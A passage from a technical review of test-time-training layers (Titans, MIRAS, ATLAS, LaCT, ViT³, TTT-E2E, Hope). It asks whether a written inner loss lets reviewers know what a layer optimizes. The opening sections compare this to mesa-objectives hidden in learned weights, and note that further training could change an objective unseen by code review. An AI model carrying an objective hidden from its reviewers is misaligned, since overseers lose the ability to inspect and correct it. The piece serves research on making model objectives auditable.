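Designers fix the squared distance but not the whole task, because training chooses what the distance compares, where the memory starts and how much each token counts. In this respect the layer resembles Hubinger and colleagues' hand-written search with a learned reward model, where an engineer has to study the trained weights to find out what the objective rewards.

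The comparison is somewhat unfair to TTT layers, because a reward model can be a large network that computes almost anything, while each number in a key or value is only a weighted sum of the numbers in one token's vector. Designers have therefore fixed a range of possible tasks that excludes a great deal. For example, the loss can't directly use the network's final output or what a user does next. How narrow the range is depends on what the token's vector contains. In a late layer, the vector carries the results of all earlier layers, which might include an estimate of the writer's age or mood. If that estimate lies along some direction in the vector, a weighted sum can extract it and make it the target.

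A defender of the layer can fairly reply that the learned parts stop changing when training ends. In Sun and colleagues' design, the inner loop updates only $W$, so the objective is at least constant during use, though some later designs let the projections change too. A constant objective is useful because a user's text can change the memory's contents but not its objective, and reviewers can examine the same projections that will run after release.

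But a mesa-objective hidden in an ordinary network's weights can be just as constant, and the inner loss is guaranteed to stay constant only until the next round of training. If a company trains its model further, the projections, starting weights and gate may all change while the line of code that defines the loss stays the same, so comparing the two versions of the code wouldn't reveal that the objective had changed.

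During use, the rule that turns a token's vector into a key and a value is constant. But in a stack of TTT layers, the vector that reaches a higher layer depends on the fast weights below, which change as the network reads. The same word can therefore produce different training examples for the higher layer at different points in a text.

### Could engineers set the projections by hand?

Even if engineers choose $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ themselves and keep the outer loop from changing them, training can still change what the keys and values contain, because it shapes the vectors those projections act on. Suppose engineers fix the key projection so that it always keeps the first two numbers of the token's vector, which held the name in the phone-book example. The layers below produce that vector, and training can rearrange it so that the first two numbers hold the phone number instead, which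 can turn the phone book into a reverse directory. If the layer below multiplies its own result $h$ by a learned matrix $A$, then the key is $\theta_K A h$, and the combined projection $\theta_K A$ is learned even though $\theta_K$ is fixed.

A target that designers choose keeps its meaning only if it comes from something training can't change, such as the pixels of an image, the angle of a rotation or the actual next word of a text. Training still shapes how the memory responds to the target, as it did through the decoder in the 2023 manuscript, but it can't change which answer is correct.

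Sun and colleagues don't report a version with fixed projections, so their results don't show how a handmade target would affect performance. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) test related choices in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, which turns one matrix in some of an existing transformer language model's layers into fast weights. They compute the target from the tokens in two learned stages, one that mixes neighbouring positions and one that projects the result. They point out that engineers could set both stages by hand so that the target is the next token's vector. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such a target raises the score of the correct next token, while a target built from the current token hardly does. In practice they let training set both stages. When they tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model without each stage in turn, removing either one hurt performance, with the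 mixing mattering most in long texts and the projection in short ones.

That result suggests that fixing the target by hand hurts performance. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) found the opposite for the mixing stage. They replaced it with a rule that the target always comes from the next position, and compared this rule with three kinds of learned mixing in a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives scores on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and use information in long texts.

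| Length of text (tokens) | Next position, chosen by hand | Learned mixing, range of three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 92.8 | 86.9–87.6 |
| 16,000 | 82.4 | 68.9–73.3 |
| 32,000 | 77.8 | 69.9–72.9 |

The two findings may be compatible. The mixing stage in Feng and colleagues' design gives the target information about later tokens, and so does a handmade rule that points to the next position. Ouyang and colleagues also trained every version on only 2 billion tokens, while Feng and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on about 35 billion. With that larger budget, the learned target beat the baseline at every length from 8,000 tokens up. A learned target needs training before it becomes useful, so some of the handmade rule's advantage may disappear with longer training.

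Neither design has a fully designer-fixed loss. Ouyang and colleagues chose the target's position by hand, but they kept a learned projection, which stops changing after training. They take the target from the network's internal vector at that position rather than from the next word itself, so training determines what the target contains.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* gives the clearest evidence that a designer-fixed target can be effective. One experiment takes a 760-million-parameter network whose layers each have a key-value binding loss and replaces all of those losses with a single one, the network's error in predicting the next token. The key and value projections then serve no purpose and are removed. The target is the token that actually comes next, which training cannot change. This replacement lowered the network's prediction loss from 2.819 to 2.806, and the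 paper treats a difference of 0.001 as negligible. Compared with the same kind of network without an inner loop, key-value binding had lowered the loss by only 0.008, while the designer-fixed target lowered it by 0.021, more than twice as much.

The old losses compared two short lists of numbers inside one layer, while the new one depends on the output of the whole network. Its gradient reaches the fast weights through all the learned layers above them, and the outer loop still chooses the starting weights. Engineers can have a target that training can't redefine and still keep performance, but in this design the loss is much broader.

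## How have later designs changed the inner objective?

Since 2024, researchers have changed the formula that measures the small model's error, the rule that turns the error into an update, and the target. They did this to improve predictions on long inputs or use chips more efficiently. Some of the resulting objectives are about as readable and fixed as the original, and others are much less so.

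### Momentum and forgetting

One option is to keep the loss and change the optimizer. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use the same squared error as TTT-MLP, $\|f(k_t; W) - v_t\|^2$, but update the small model in two stages:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad W_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\, W_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the momentum, a running total of recent gradient steps. The number $\eta_t$ sets how much of that total carries over to the next token, $\theta_t$ is the step size, and $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the memory that the layer erases. All three vary from token to token, and the outer loop learns how to set them.

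Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because people tend to remember events that violate their expectations. The name can mislead, because the gradient reflects only the gap between the memory's output for a key and the value that the learned projections produce. A sentence that would shock a reader produces no "surprise" if the memory already returns the right values for its keys.

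The layer uses momentum because gradients can become very small after a few large corrections. Without it, the layer would store little about the tokens that follow a striking event, even when those tokens matter. With momentum, the memory keeps changing for a while, but in the direction set by the earlier tokens.

Momentum can work against the written loss. In the earlier two-number example, with a step size of 0.5 and the halved loss, the first write moves the memory's answer for the key (1, 0) from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), halfway to the value (0, 1). Suppose the next tokens have keys perpendicular to (1, 0) and produce no gradient, and the layer erases nothing. If $\eta$ is 0.5, momentum adds 0.25, then 0.125, and the answer approaches the correct value. If $\eta$ is 0.9, the answer is (0, 0.95) after one more token and (0, 1.355) after two, and keeps growing towards (0, 5). Once the answer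 passes (0, 1), the error on that key rises even though the layer is following its update rule exactly.

Forgetting frees up space in a memory of limited size, but it too can override the loss. Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 1 and the memory already returns the correct value for a key, so the gradient is zero. Without momentum, the layer erases that value and writes nothing in its place. Gated DeltaNet erases before measuring the error, so it would write the value again.

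Forgetting and momentum both improved performance. Removing forgetting raised perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0, and removing momentum raised it almost as much. In a separate comparison of models with 760 million parameters, the Titans memory reached a perplexity of 20.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 24.2 for a TTT layer. On one version of a test of finding a piece of information hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, the Titans memory scored 80.6% and the TTT layer scored zero.

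The Titans loss is still explicit and narrow, but a reviewer can learn less from it about what the memory will do, and training now controls three gates instead of the one in TTT-Linear. Publishing a formula also doesn't make a system fully readable. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the model, reports that the results were hard to reproduce because code was missing and some design choices weren't fully specified.

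### Other ways to measure an error

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, noticed that almost all existing sequence layers use either a dot product or a squared error as their inner loss. They propose a framework called MIRAS, in which engineers choose four things: the type of memory, the loss, a retention term that protects what the memory already holds, and the optimizer. The memory then solves a problem of the form

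$$W_t = \arg\min_W \; \tilde{\ell}(W; k_t, v_t) + \text{Ret}_t(W, W_{t-1})$$

The first term rewards fitting the new key and value, and the second penalizes moving away from the old memory. An ordinary gradient step already fits this pattern, because it minimizes a linear approximation of the loss plus the squared distance from the old weights divided by twice the step size. A reader who looks only at the loss therefore misses the second term.

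The researchers built three models within this framework, each with a two-layer network as its memory. Moneta raises the size of each error to the third power. Memora keeps the squared error but changes the retention term, so that the memory's weights stay positive and add up to a constant. Yaad uses a version of the Huber loss, a standard tool for data with outliers:

$$\mathcal{H}(a) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 & \text{if } |a| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|a| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{if } |a| > \delta \end{cases}$$

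Yaad uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts errors above a threshold $\delta$ only in proportion to their size. If an error doubles from 2 to 4, the correction doubles under the squared error but stays the same under the Huber loss with a threshold of 1, so one strange token can't distort the memory as much. Yaad's designers wrote both forms of the loss, but the threshold between them varies from token to token, and training determines how.

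Behrouz and colleagues say they changed the loss because the squared error is sensitive to noise. This explains Yaad but not Moneta, which reacts more strongly to outliers because its correction quadruples when the error doubles. They report that Moneta did best on a retrieval test with synthetic noise, but at 8,000 tokens it scored 98.8% and the ordinary TTT layer scored 98.0%. When they varied the power between 1 and 4, the results followed no steady trend, with 3 the best value and 4 the worst.

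At 1.3 billion parameters, the three models had perplexities between 15.2 and 15.9 on Wikipedia text, compared with 16.4 for Gated DeltaNet and 18.5 for a transformer. The new losses probably explain only part of this improvement. Removing either half of Yaad's loss lowered its average score on language tasks by about one point, while removing retention lowered it by more than three. Using the same threshold for every token lowered it by 1.8 points, which is some evidence that a less adaptable loss performs worse.

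The MIRAS losses are explicit and as narrow as the squared error, but the layer sometimes follows the gradient of a slightly different formula from the one in the model's description. Absolute values have a sharp corner that can make training unstable, so Behrouz and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations.

### Learning from many tokens at once

A layer that updates on one token at a time may store individual tokens well and still miss how they fit together. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, therefore apply the squared error to a window of the last $c$ tokens:

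$$\sum_{i=t-c+1}^{t} \gamma_i^{(t)} \, \| f(k_i; W) - v_i \|^2$$

The resulting update is called the Omega rule. A window of one token gives the delta rule, and a window as long as the text would fit everything so far. The design uses a shorter window because the layer would otherwise have to store every past key and value, and old material may no longer be relevant.

The weights $\gamma$ are gates between 0 and 1 that depend on the input, so the layer can ignore some tokens in the window. The gates can change which answer minimizes the loss. Suppose a window holds two tokens with the same key, the older with value (0, 1) and the newer with value (1, 0). If both gates are 1, the loss is lowest at (0.5, 0.5). If the older token's gate is 0, it is lowest at (1, 0). Designers choose the length of the window, but the layer learns during training how to weight the tokens in it.

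ATLAS also enlarges the keys. The length of a key limits how many pairs a matrix memory can keep apart, so Behrouz and colleagues add products of the key's numbers as extra inputs. With keys of 64 numbers, products of up to two of them give 2,145 inputs. Behrouz and colleagues report accuracy above 80% at a length of 10 million tokens on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents. The loss is still narrow by the earlier definition, since it compares lists of numbers inside one layer. But a reviewer has to follow many more of those numbers at each step.

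The developers of LaCT, the large-chunk design in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, were more concerned with hardware. They sum the loss over a chunk of at least 2,000 tokens and take one step per chunk, which uses up to 70% of a chip's computing capacity. For each token the loss is the negative dot product,

$$\ell(W; x_i) = -\, f(k_i; W) \cdot v_i$$

with a learned step size that weights each token. Since the update ignores the order of tokens within a chunk, LaCT adds ordinary attention over a short window. As *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the language version, each token reads the memory left by the previous chunk, so the current chunk isn't in the memory yet.

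The dot-product loss has no minimum for a matrix memory, so LaCT's developers rescale the fast weights to a fixed size after each update. This keeps the answers from growing without limit, and the layer can lower the loss further only by changing their direction. The loss and the rescaling together define a sensible objective, but they are in different parts of the code. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a later variant that further restrains the fast weights with a set of anchor weights, which serve as a stable reference while the fast weights change.

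LaCT's best version also passes each gradient through an optimizer called Muon, which ATLAS uses too. A gradient matrix usually changes the memory strongly in some directions and weakly in others, and Muon makes these changes about equally strong. If the change is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, both become roughly 1. Muon improved results in LaCT's tests, but with it the size of a correction no longer shows how wrong the memory was.

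Updating less often makes a larger memory practical. Fast weights can make up 40% of the parameters in LaCT, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier methods, so an inner loss as narrow as before can now change a much larger share of the network. In language models with up to 3 billion parameters, LaCT had lower loss late in the text than DeltaNet with the same window attention. Its developers also adapted a 14-billion-parameter video model to use it.

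### Choosing a loss that training can work with

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ViT³*, compared inner losses directly. They replaced the attention in a standard image classifier with TTT layers, kept everything else the same, and trained one model per loss on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. (The model they went on to build also goes by the name ViTTT.)

| Inner loss | Accuracy |
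|---|---|
| Squared error | 79.2% |
| Dot product | 78.9% |
| Root of the mean squared error | 78.8% |
| Smoothed absolute error | 78.1% |
| Absolute error | 76.5% |

The first three are nearly equal. Han and colleagues trace the poor result for absolute error to the outer loop, which can improve the value projection only if a small change in a value changes the inner gradient. With squared error it does, because the gradient contains the difference between the answer and the value. With absolute error, the gradient contains only the sign of that difference, which a small change almost never flips, so the outer loop cannot train the value projection. Han and colleagues advise against any loss whose mixed second derivative with respect to the answer and the value is zero almost everywhere, as it is for absolute error.

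This advice conflicts with the safety argument because it favours losses whose targets training can reshape. The result for absolute error also gives a rough idea of how much a fixed value projection might reduce accuracy. With almost no training signal for that projection, the classifier reached 76.5%, 2.7 points lower than with squared error. Absolute error also discards the size of each mistake, so the fixed projection may account for only part of the drop.

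ViT³ is more designer-fixed than TTT-Linear in its step size. Han and colleagues set it to 1 for all tokens because learning a step size for each token generally did worse on images. But they point out that, for a matrix memory with the squared error, doubling every key and value has the same effect as quadrupling the step size. Training can therefore partly undo the designers' choice by rescaling the key and value projections, though this may be hard to learn in practice.

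The final model uses the dot-product loss and takes one inner step on the whole image. The small version reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for a transformer of similar size. Two or three inner steps helped slightly in earlier tests, but with four, training became unstable and accuracy never got above 57%.

### Targets that look ahead

In all of these designs, a token's key and value both come from that token. Feng and colleagues object that such a loss encourages the memory to memorize the current token, when a language model needs to predict the next one. In-Place TTT therefore uses a target, $\hat{v}_t$, that contains information about later tokens:

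$$\ell(W) = -\sum_t f(k_t; W) \cdot \hat{v}_t$$

This is again the dot-product loss, and only the content of the target differs. Ouyang and colleagues criticize targets of this kind as learned stand-ins with no direct tie to next-token prediction, so they take theirs from the network's own vector at the next position.

Both losses still compare lists of numbers inside one layer, so they depend on a small set of quantities. But a loss is narrow only if it can also be lowered without knowledge of anything else, and this becomes doubtful when the target describes what comes next. Knowing some geography, for example, helps predict the token after "The capital of France is". How much of that knowledge the updates can add depends on the memory, which in In-Place TTT is a single matrix.

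*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* goes further and drops the separate target for each layer. Its method, TTT-E2E, uses the ordinary training loss of a language model,

$$\ell_t(W) = -\log p(x_t \mid \text{earlier tokens}; W)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%. The aim is to compress a long prompt into weights in the same way that ordinary training compresses its texts.

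The inner loop updates feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Everything else stays frozen because updating other parts, such as the attention layers, made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed during use, to preserve what the network learned in earlier training. The network attends to the last 8,000 tokens and takes a gradient step every 1,000.

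At 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E's advantage in prediction loss over a full-attention transformer stayed the same as the context grew to 128,000 tokens, while Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2 fell behind. TTT-E2E was also 2.7 times faster than the transformer at that length.

The loss is explicit but broad, and its target comes from the text, not from training. The designer fixes less than this suggests, partly because the starting weights matter. In a small demonstration, researchers removed attention from a transformer, let it learn from the text during use, and compared two ways of training its starting weights. Learning during use barely helped when the outer loop had ignored the later updates. When the outer loop had trained the weights to perform well after those updates, the network did almost as well as one with full attention. Both versions had the same inner loss, so the difference came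 entirely from what the outer loop had learned.

TTT-E2E also takes a gradient step on the network's own output once that output has filled a batch of 1,000 tokens. The "token that actually came next" is then one the network produced. Training shaped the network that produces those tokens, so for long answers training can influence the target, which it can't do when the network is only reading.

### Keys and values that change during use

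In the designs described so far, the rules that produce the targets stay the same after training. *Nested Learning* (2025) drops this restriction in Hope, an architecture with a sequence model that learns the rule for changing its own weights. Hope is meant for continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge and skills after training. A second component updates different memories at different rates, so some hold information for longer.

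*VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying part to images, describes it as five coupled memories. One stores content, two produce the keys and values, and the other two govern the step size and how much the layer retains. In outline, the content memory $M$ learns from

$$\ell\big(M_{t-1}(k_t),\, v_t\big), \qquad k_t = M^{\text{key}}_{t-1}(x_t), \qquad v_t = M^{\text{value}}_{t-1}(x_t)$$

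Hope differs in replacing $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ with memories that change as the text goes on, as the subscripts on $M^{\text{key}}$ and $M^{\text{value}}$ indicate. In Sun and colleagues' layer, $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ stay the same from the first token to the last. In the phone-book example, turning the phone book into a reverse directory required different projections, and therefore further training. In a layer like Hope's, this could in principle happen partway through a text, and the text itself would help cause it.

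A reviewer can still read the code that updates the five memories, but can no longer determine from the trained weights before release what the content memory will be learning by the ten-thousandth token. A self-modifying design also needs a new safeguard to stop the memory from lowering its loss by changing its own target, a shortcut that Sun and colleagues' layer rules out.

*Nested Learning* reports promising results in language modelling and in tests of long-context reasoning and continual learning. *VisionHOPE* reports that the unconstrained updates made the system unstable on images, and adds a scheme to control the step size. So there are practical as well as safety reasons to limit how far such a layer can change itself.

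### The designs compared

The table compares the designs on the three properties from the safety argument. "Form" in the last column means the formula of the loss, excluding its learned numbers.

| Design | Inner loss | What the inner loop updates | Written down? | Narrow? | What designers fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | Squared error | A small network | Yes, but momentum and forgetting can override it | Yes | Form |
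| Moneta | Cubed error | A two-layer network | Yes | Yes | Form |
| Yaad | Squared or absolute error, depending on a threshold | A two-layer network | Yes | Yes | Form, but not the threshold |
| Memora | Squared error | A two-layer network | Yes, with an unusual retention term | Yes | Form |
| ATLAS | Squared error over a window | A small network | Yes | Yes | Form and length of window |
| LaCT | Negative dot product over a chunk | Up to 40% of all weights | Yes, but the limit on its size is in the update | Yes | Form and size of chunk |
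| ViT³ | Negative dot product over an image | Small networks | Yes | Yes | Form and nominal step size |
| In-Place TTT | Negative dot product with a forward-looking target | One matrix in some layers | Yes | Partly | Form |
| TTT-E2E | Next-token prediction loss | Feed-forward layers in the last quarter of blocks | Yes | No | Form, and the target when reading a user's text |
| Hope | Match between keys and values that change during use | Five coupled memories | Only the rules of change | Yes, at any one token | The rules of change |

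Every design has an explicit formula for its inner loss, so explicitness barely distinguishes them. Combining a narrow loss with a target that isn't learned is harder. The losses that stay inside one layer get their targets from learned projections, while TTT-E2E gets its target from the text but has the broadest loss of all.

### Layers in released models

Of the ideas in this research, the delta rule has reached the largest released models. Kimi Delta Attention, the layer in the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, is a close relative of Gated DeltaNet. In the MIRAS framework, Behrouz and colleagues classify Gated DeltaNet as a matrix memory with a squared-error loss, plain gradient descent and a forgetting term. Kimi Delta Attention's objective is therefore similar to that of Titans, but its memory is simpler and it doesn't use momentum. Published experiments with the more elaborate objectives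 use far smaller models, with up to 760 million parameters for Titans, 1.3 billion for the MIRAS models, 3 billion for TTT-E2E, 4 billion for In-Place TTT and 14 billion for LaCT's video model.

Large models also tend to combine these layers with attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* describes two patterns in recent frontier models that use linear attention, a broad family that includes delta-rule layers. The first, which it illustrates with work by the Kimi team and NVIDIA, places a few full attention layers among the linear ones. The second uses sliding-window attention, so the memory needed doesn't grow with the length of the text. In both, some information from earlier tokens passes through attention layers, whose code contains no inner loss.

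It is possible to derive a loss for attention as well. In the ATLAS paper, Behrouz and colleagues write its output for a query $q$ as the vector $m$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i s(k_i, q)\, \| v_i - m \|^2$$

where $s$ measures how well each key matches the query. The solution is the average of the values, weighted by $s$, which is what attention computes. By this standard every transformer already has an inner objective that people can write down, although its engineers never had to choose one. A formula that fits a layer's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that designers control what the layer does.

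## Does the layer pursue the loss written in its code?

The safety argument for a written loss depends on the loss explaining what the layer does. If a layer works equally well while its loss goes up, a reviewer learns little from reading the loss, however clear the code is. Researchers have investigated this by proving that some TTT layers are identical to layers with no loss in their code, and by altering the inner updates and measuring how well the whole network still performs.

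### The same computation with and without a loss

Sun and colleagues prove two such equivalences. One concerns a small model that is a bare matrix, starts at zero and treats the whole text as a single mini-batch, so the layer computes every gradient at the starting weights. For the token at position $s$, the gradient of the squared error is then

$$2\,(W_0 k_s - v_s)\,k_s^\top = -2\,v_s k_s^\top$$

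With a step size of one half, each step adds $v_s k_s^\top$ to the memory. After $t$ tokens, the memory and the output are

$$W_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} v_s k_s^\top, \qquad z_t = W_t q_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} v_s\,(k_s \cdot q_t)$$

This is the definition of linear attention. The squared error is supposed to compare the memory's output, $W_0 k_s$, with the target, but here that output is zero for every token, so the comparison doesn't affect the result. Sun and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter networks with this layer and with a simplified form of linear attention, and both reached a perplexity of 15.23.

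The other equivalence is with self-attention, and it uses a learner that has no weights. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard tool in statistics, predicts the output for a new input by averaging the outputs of past examples, with more weight on examples whose inputs resemble the new one. If the outputs are the values and the resemblance between a key and a query is $e^{k_s \cdot q_t}$, the prediction is

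$$z_t = \frac{\sum_{s} e^{k_s \cdot q_t}\, v_s}{\sum_{s} e^{k_s \cdot q_t}}$$

which is self-attention. For example, if the layer has stored the values (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the first one's key matches the query three times as strongly, the output is (0.25, 0.75). "Training" this learner only means adding each new key and value to a list. The layer takes no gradient step and needs no loss, although the ATLAS formula for attention derives the same average by minimizing a weighted squared error.

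The same layer could be written as a running sum or as gradient descent on a loss, and no test of its behaviour could tell the versions apart. A loss in the code is therefore not evidence that the layer pursues it, but the absence of one doesn't show that the layer has no goal. For example, a simple formula with no loss in it gives the straight line that minimizes the squared error for a set of points. To learn more, researchers have to change the loss, or how well the layer minimizes it, and see whether the network's performance changes.

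### Lowering the loss further

Liu and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind to test the common view that a test-time-training layer stores key-value pairs and later retrieves them. If that view is right, fitting the pairs more closely should help the network, or at least not harm it. They used a 760-million-parameter language model built on LaCT layers, a smaller LaCT model that draws a scene from a new viewpoint, and an image classifier built on ViT³. All three use the dot-product loss.

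Increasing the number of inner gradient steps in trained models, without changing anything else, lowered the inner loss but made performance steadily worse in both language modelling and view synthesis.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, the outer loop trained the rest of the network to work with a particular number of inner steps, so any other number puts the network in conditions it wasn't trained for, an explanation Liu and colleagues also give. Second, a lower dot-product loss doesn't mean a more accurate memory, as the overshooting answers in the two-number example showed.

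Other designs give different results. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) keeps a language model's weights fixed and runs gradient descent on a few memory vectors placed in front of its input. The inner loss is the model's error in predicting the tokens of a text, and the model must then answer questions using only the memory vectors. Some of the models became more accurate when they ran more steps than in training, and a lower inner loss went together with more correct answers. Here the target is the text itself, so a lower loss means that the memory contains more of what the questions ask about. In LaCT, the target is the output of a learned value projection, so a closer match is not necessarily useful.

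Training influenced what GradMem stored, even though its target was fixed. The texts were lists of keys and values, and the questions asked only for values. The loss counted keys and values equally, but the memory reproduced values better than keys.

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, tested a layer that minimizes its loss more fully than any TTT layer described so far. At every token, its matrix memory exactly minimizes a squared error summed over all earlier tokens, with less weight on older tokens and a penalty on large weights. An iterative solver finds this minimum, usually in 30 steps. With no solver steps, the layer is gated linear attention, a running sum with forgetting.

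When Von Oswald and colleagues reduced the number of solver steps in a trained one-billion-parameter model, its predictions got worse, especially late in the text. This could have happened just because the model had been trained with 30 steps. But when they set the solver to stop as soon as its answer was accurate enough, it needed only about 9 steps on average, and the model performed as well as before. The number of steps didn't matter much as long as the layer came close enough to the minimum, so minimizing this layer's loss is part of how the network works.

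MesaNet's gain over simpler layers is small, though. In networks with the same overall design, trained on the same 50 billion tokens, perplexity was 10.99 for gated linear attention, 10.89 for Gated DeltaNet (which takes one squared-error step per token), and 10.83 for MesaNet.

### Training with the loss reversed

Liu and colleagues replaced gradient descent with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that every update raised the inner loss, and trained each network from scratch with this change. In a separate test, they had the layer compute its output from the key instead of the query.

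| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis, image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

The networks trained with ascent did about as well as the originals, and two of the three did slightly better. For a dot-product loss, ascent is the same as descent on the negated loss, so these layers worked about as well with the opposite objective.

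The earlier example, with a key of (1, 0), a value of (0, 1) and a step size of 0.5, shows why. After one write, descent on the dot-product loss makes the memory return (0, 0.5), and ascent makes it return (0, −0.5). If the outer loop reverses the sign of either the value projection or the weights that read the layer's output, the rest of the network receives the same numbers.

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) generalizes this result. Suppose the small model ends in a matrix $W_1$ with no bias (a constant added to the output), the loss is the dot product, and the network reads the layer's output through a matrix $P$. Then ascent from $(W_1, P)$ and descent from $(-W_1, -P)$ give identical outputs at every token, even when the small model has earlier layers that also learn. The gradient for $W_1$ doesn't depend on $W_1$, and the gradients for the earlier layers change sign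 when $W_1$ does, so throughout the text the two versions' earlier layers stay identical and their final matrices stay opposite in sign.

So for every network trained with ascent, there is a matching one trained with descent, as long as the conditions hold. We should therefore expect similar performance after retraining, and this similarity can't show whether the layer is acting as a memory. Hu adds that the result doesn't guarantee that two separately trained networks will be mirror images. The result also applies only to the part of a layer whose updates change direction. The code for ViT³ has two sets of fast weights, and Hu found that the ascent option reverses the updates to only one of them.

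The squared error lacks this symmetry because its gradient contains the memory's current answer. The table shows the second number of the answer when the same write is repeated under each rule. The correct value is 1.

| Writes | Descent, squared error | Ascent, squared error | Ascent, sign reversed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −2.375 | 2.375 |

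Descent moves the memory toward its target, while ascent moves it away faster with each write, and reversing the sign fixes only the first row. Hu tested whether this matters by training networks to sort examples into eight classes after seeing 12 labelled ones. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent. Reducing the loss therefore helped, but the outer loop also learned to make good use of a memory that moves away from its targets. The gap could differ in a language model, because the test used a very small network, a plain squared error and one set of training settings.

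### Does the memory need its queries?

The results for queries are harder to interpret. In the view-synthesis model, Liu and colleagues found that queries and keys occupy clearly different regions, so the small model is trained on keys but applied to queries that don't resemble them. They argue that the model therefore can't reliably retrieve what it has stored. They also point out that ordinary attention would usually break down if each token used its own key as its query, since every token would mostly attend to itself.

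However, in LaCT's language version, as *Universal Test-Time Training* describes it, a token reads only what earlier chunks wrote, so it can't retrieve its own entry. Using the key as the query then means looking up what similar earlier tokens stored, which is reasonable for a memory. Most of Sun and colleagues' models use a single projection for both keys and queries. The mismatch between queries and keys is better evidence against retrieval, but Liu and colleagues show it only for view synthesis.

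### How far the linear-attention result reaches

Liu and colleagues explain their findings with a theorem that extends the equivalence with linear attention to much more complicated small models. Write the small model as $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for all of its layers except the last. After one gradient step on a key $k$, the output for a query $q$ is

$$o = \big(W_t + g\,\phi_t(k)^\top\big)\,\phi_{t+1}(q), \qquad g = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(k)}$$

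The step adds an outer product of two vectors to the last matrix, as linear attention does, with $g$ in place of the value and $\phi_t(k)$ in place of the key. These products are summed over the whole text, and momentum changes only how much each one contributes to the sum.

For the dot-product loss, $g$ is the value times the step size. For the halved squared error, it is $\eta\,(v - f(k))$, which includes the memory's current output. In the earlier example, where the memory returns (0, 0.5) and the new value is (1, 0), $g$ is (0.5, −0.25), and the −0.25 erases part of the old entry. The theorem shows only that the update has the form of a sum, so a delta-rule layer counts as linear attention in this broad sense and still corrects its errors.

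The theorem also requires the last layer to be linear and have no bias. The small models in Sun and colleagues' released code have a bias and end in a normalization step, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans and ATLAS, but they tested only LaCT and ViT³.

They then simplified both designs one step at a time until only linear attention was left, and retrained at each stage. The table shows the results, with each row keeping all the changes above it.

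| Change | Language model, perplexity | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 16.43 | 79.34% |
| Update only the small model's last layer | 15.93 | 79.63% |
| Stop rescaling the fast weights | 16.31 | no change |
| Replace the small network with one matrix | 16.23 | 79.39% |
| Use the same step size for every token | 16.12 | no change |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | no change |
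| Remove Muon (for the classifier, gradient normalization) | 16.80 | 79.54% |

The language model performs best when the inner loop changes only the last layer. Plain linear attention, in the table's final row, is 0.37 points worse than the original and 0.87 worse than the best version. Most of that decline comes from the last step, when Liu and colleagues removed Muon. Muon is a part of the optimizer that equalizes the strength of a gradient in different directions, so a reviewer who read only the loss would miss the component that made the most difference. Since the table gives a single figure for each version, gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 may not mean much.

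Speed is also an incentive to simplify the layer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, linear attention processed about 125 million tokens per second, compared with 4.3 million for the original layer. If companies simplify the layer for speed, the small model's learning is one of the first things they will remove.

### Changing a finished model

A network trained with ascent has adapted to it. Hu studied the separate question of what happens when the updates change after training, using released TTT-Linear models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Their inner loss is a squared error. Hu kept every outer-loop weight fixed, changed only the inner gradient, and measured perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, in windows of 2,048 tokens.

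| Inner update | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Without the memory's own prediction | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Without the prediction, original strength restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Without updates, perplexity rises by a factor of 4.2 in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger. These networks have no attention layers, so they can carry information over long distances only through the fast weights, and freezing those weights removes nearly all of the networks' memory. Reversing the updates is far worse than having none, because the rest of the network is trained to use a certain kind of output from the layer and now receives output that is systematically wrong.

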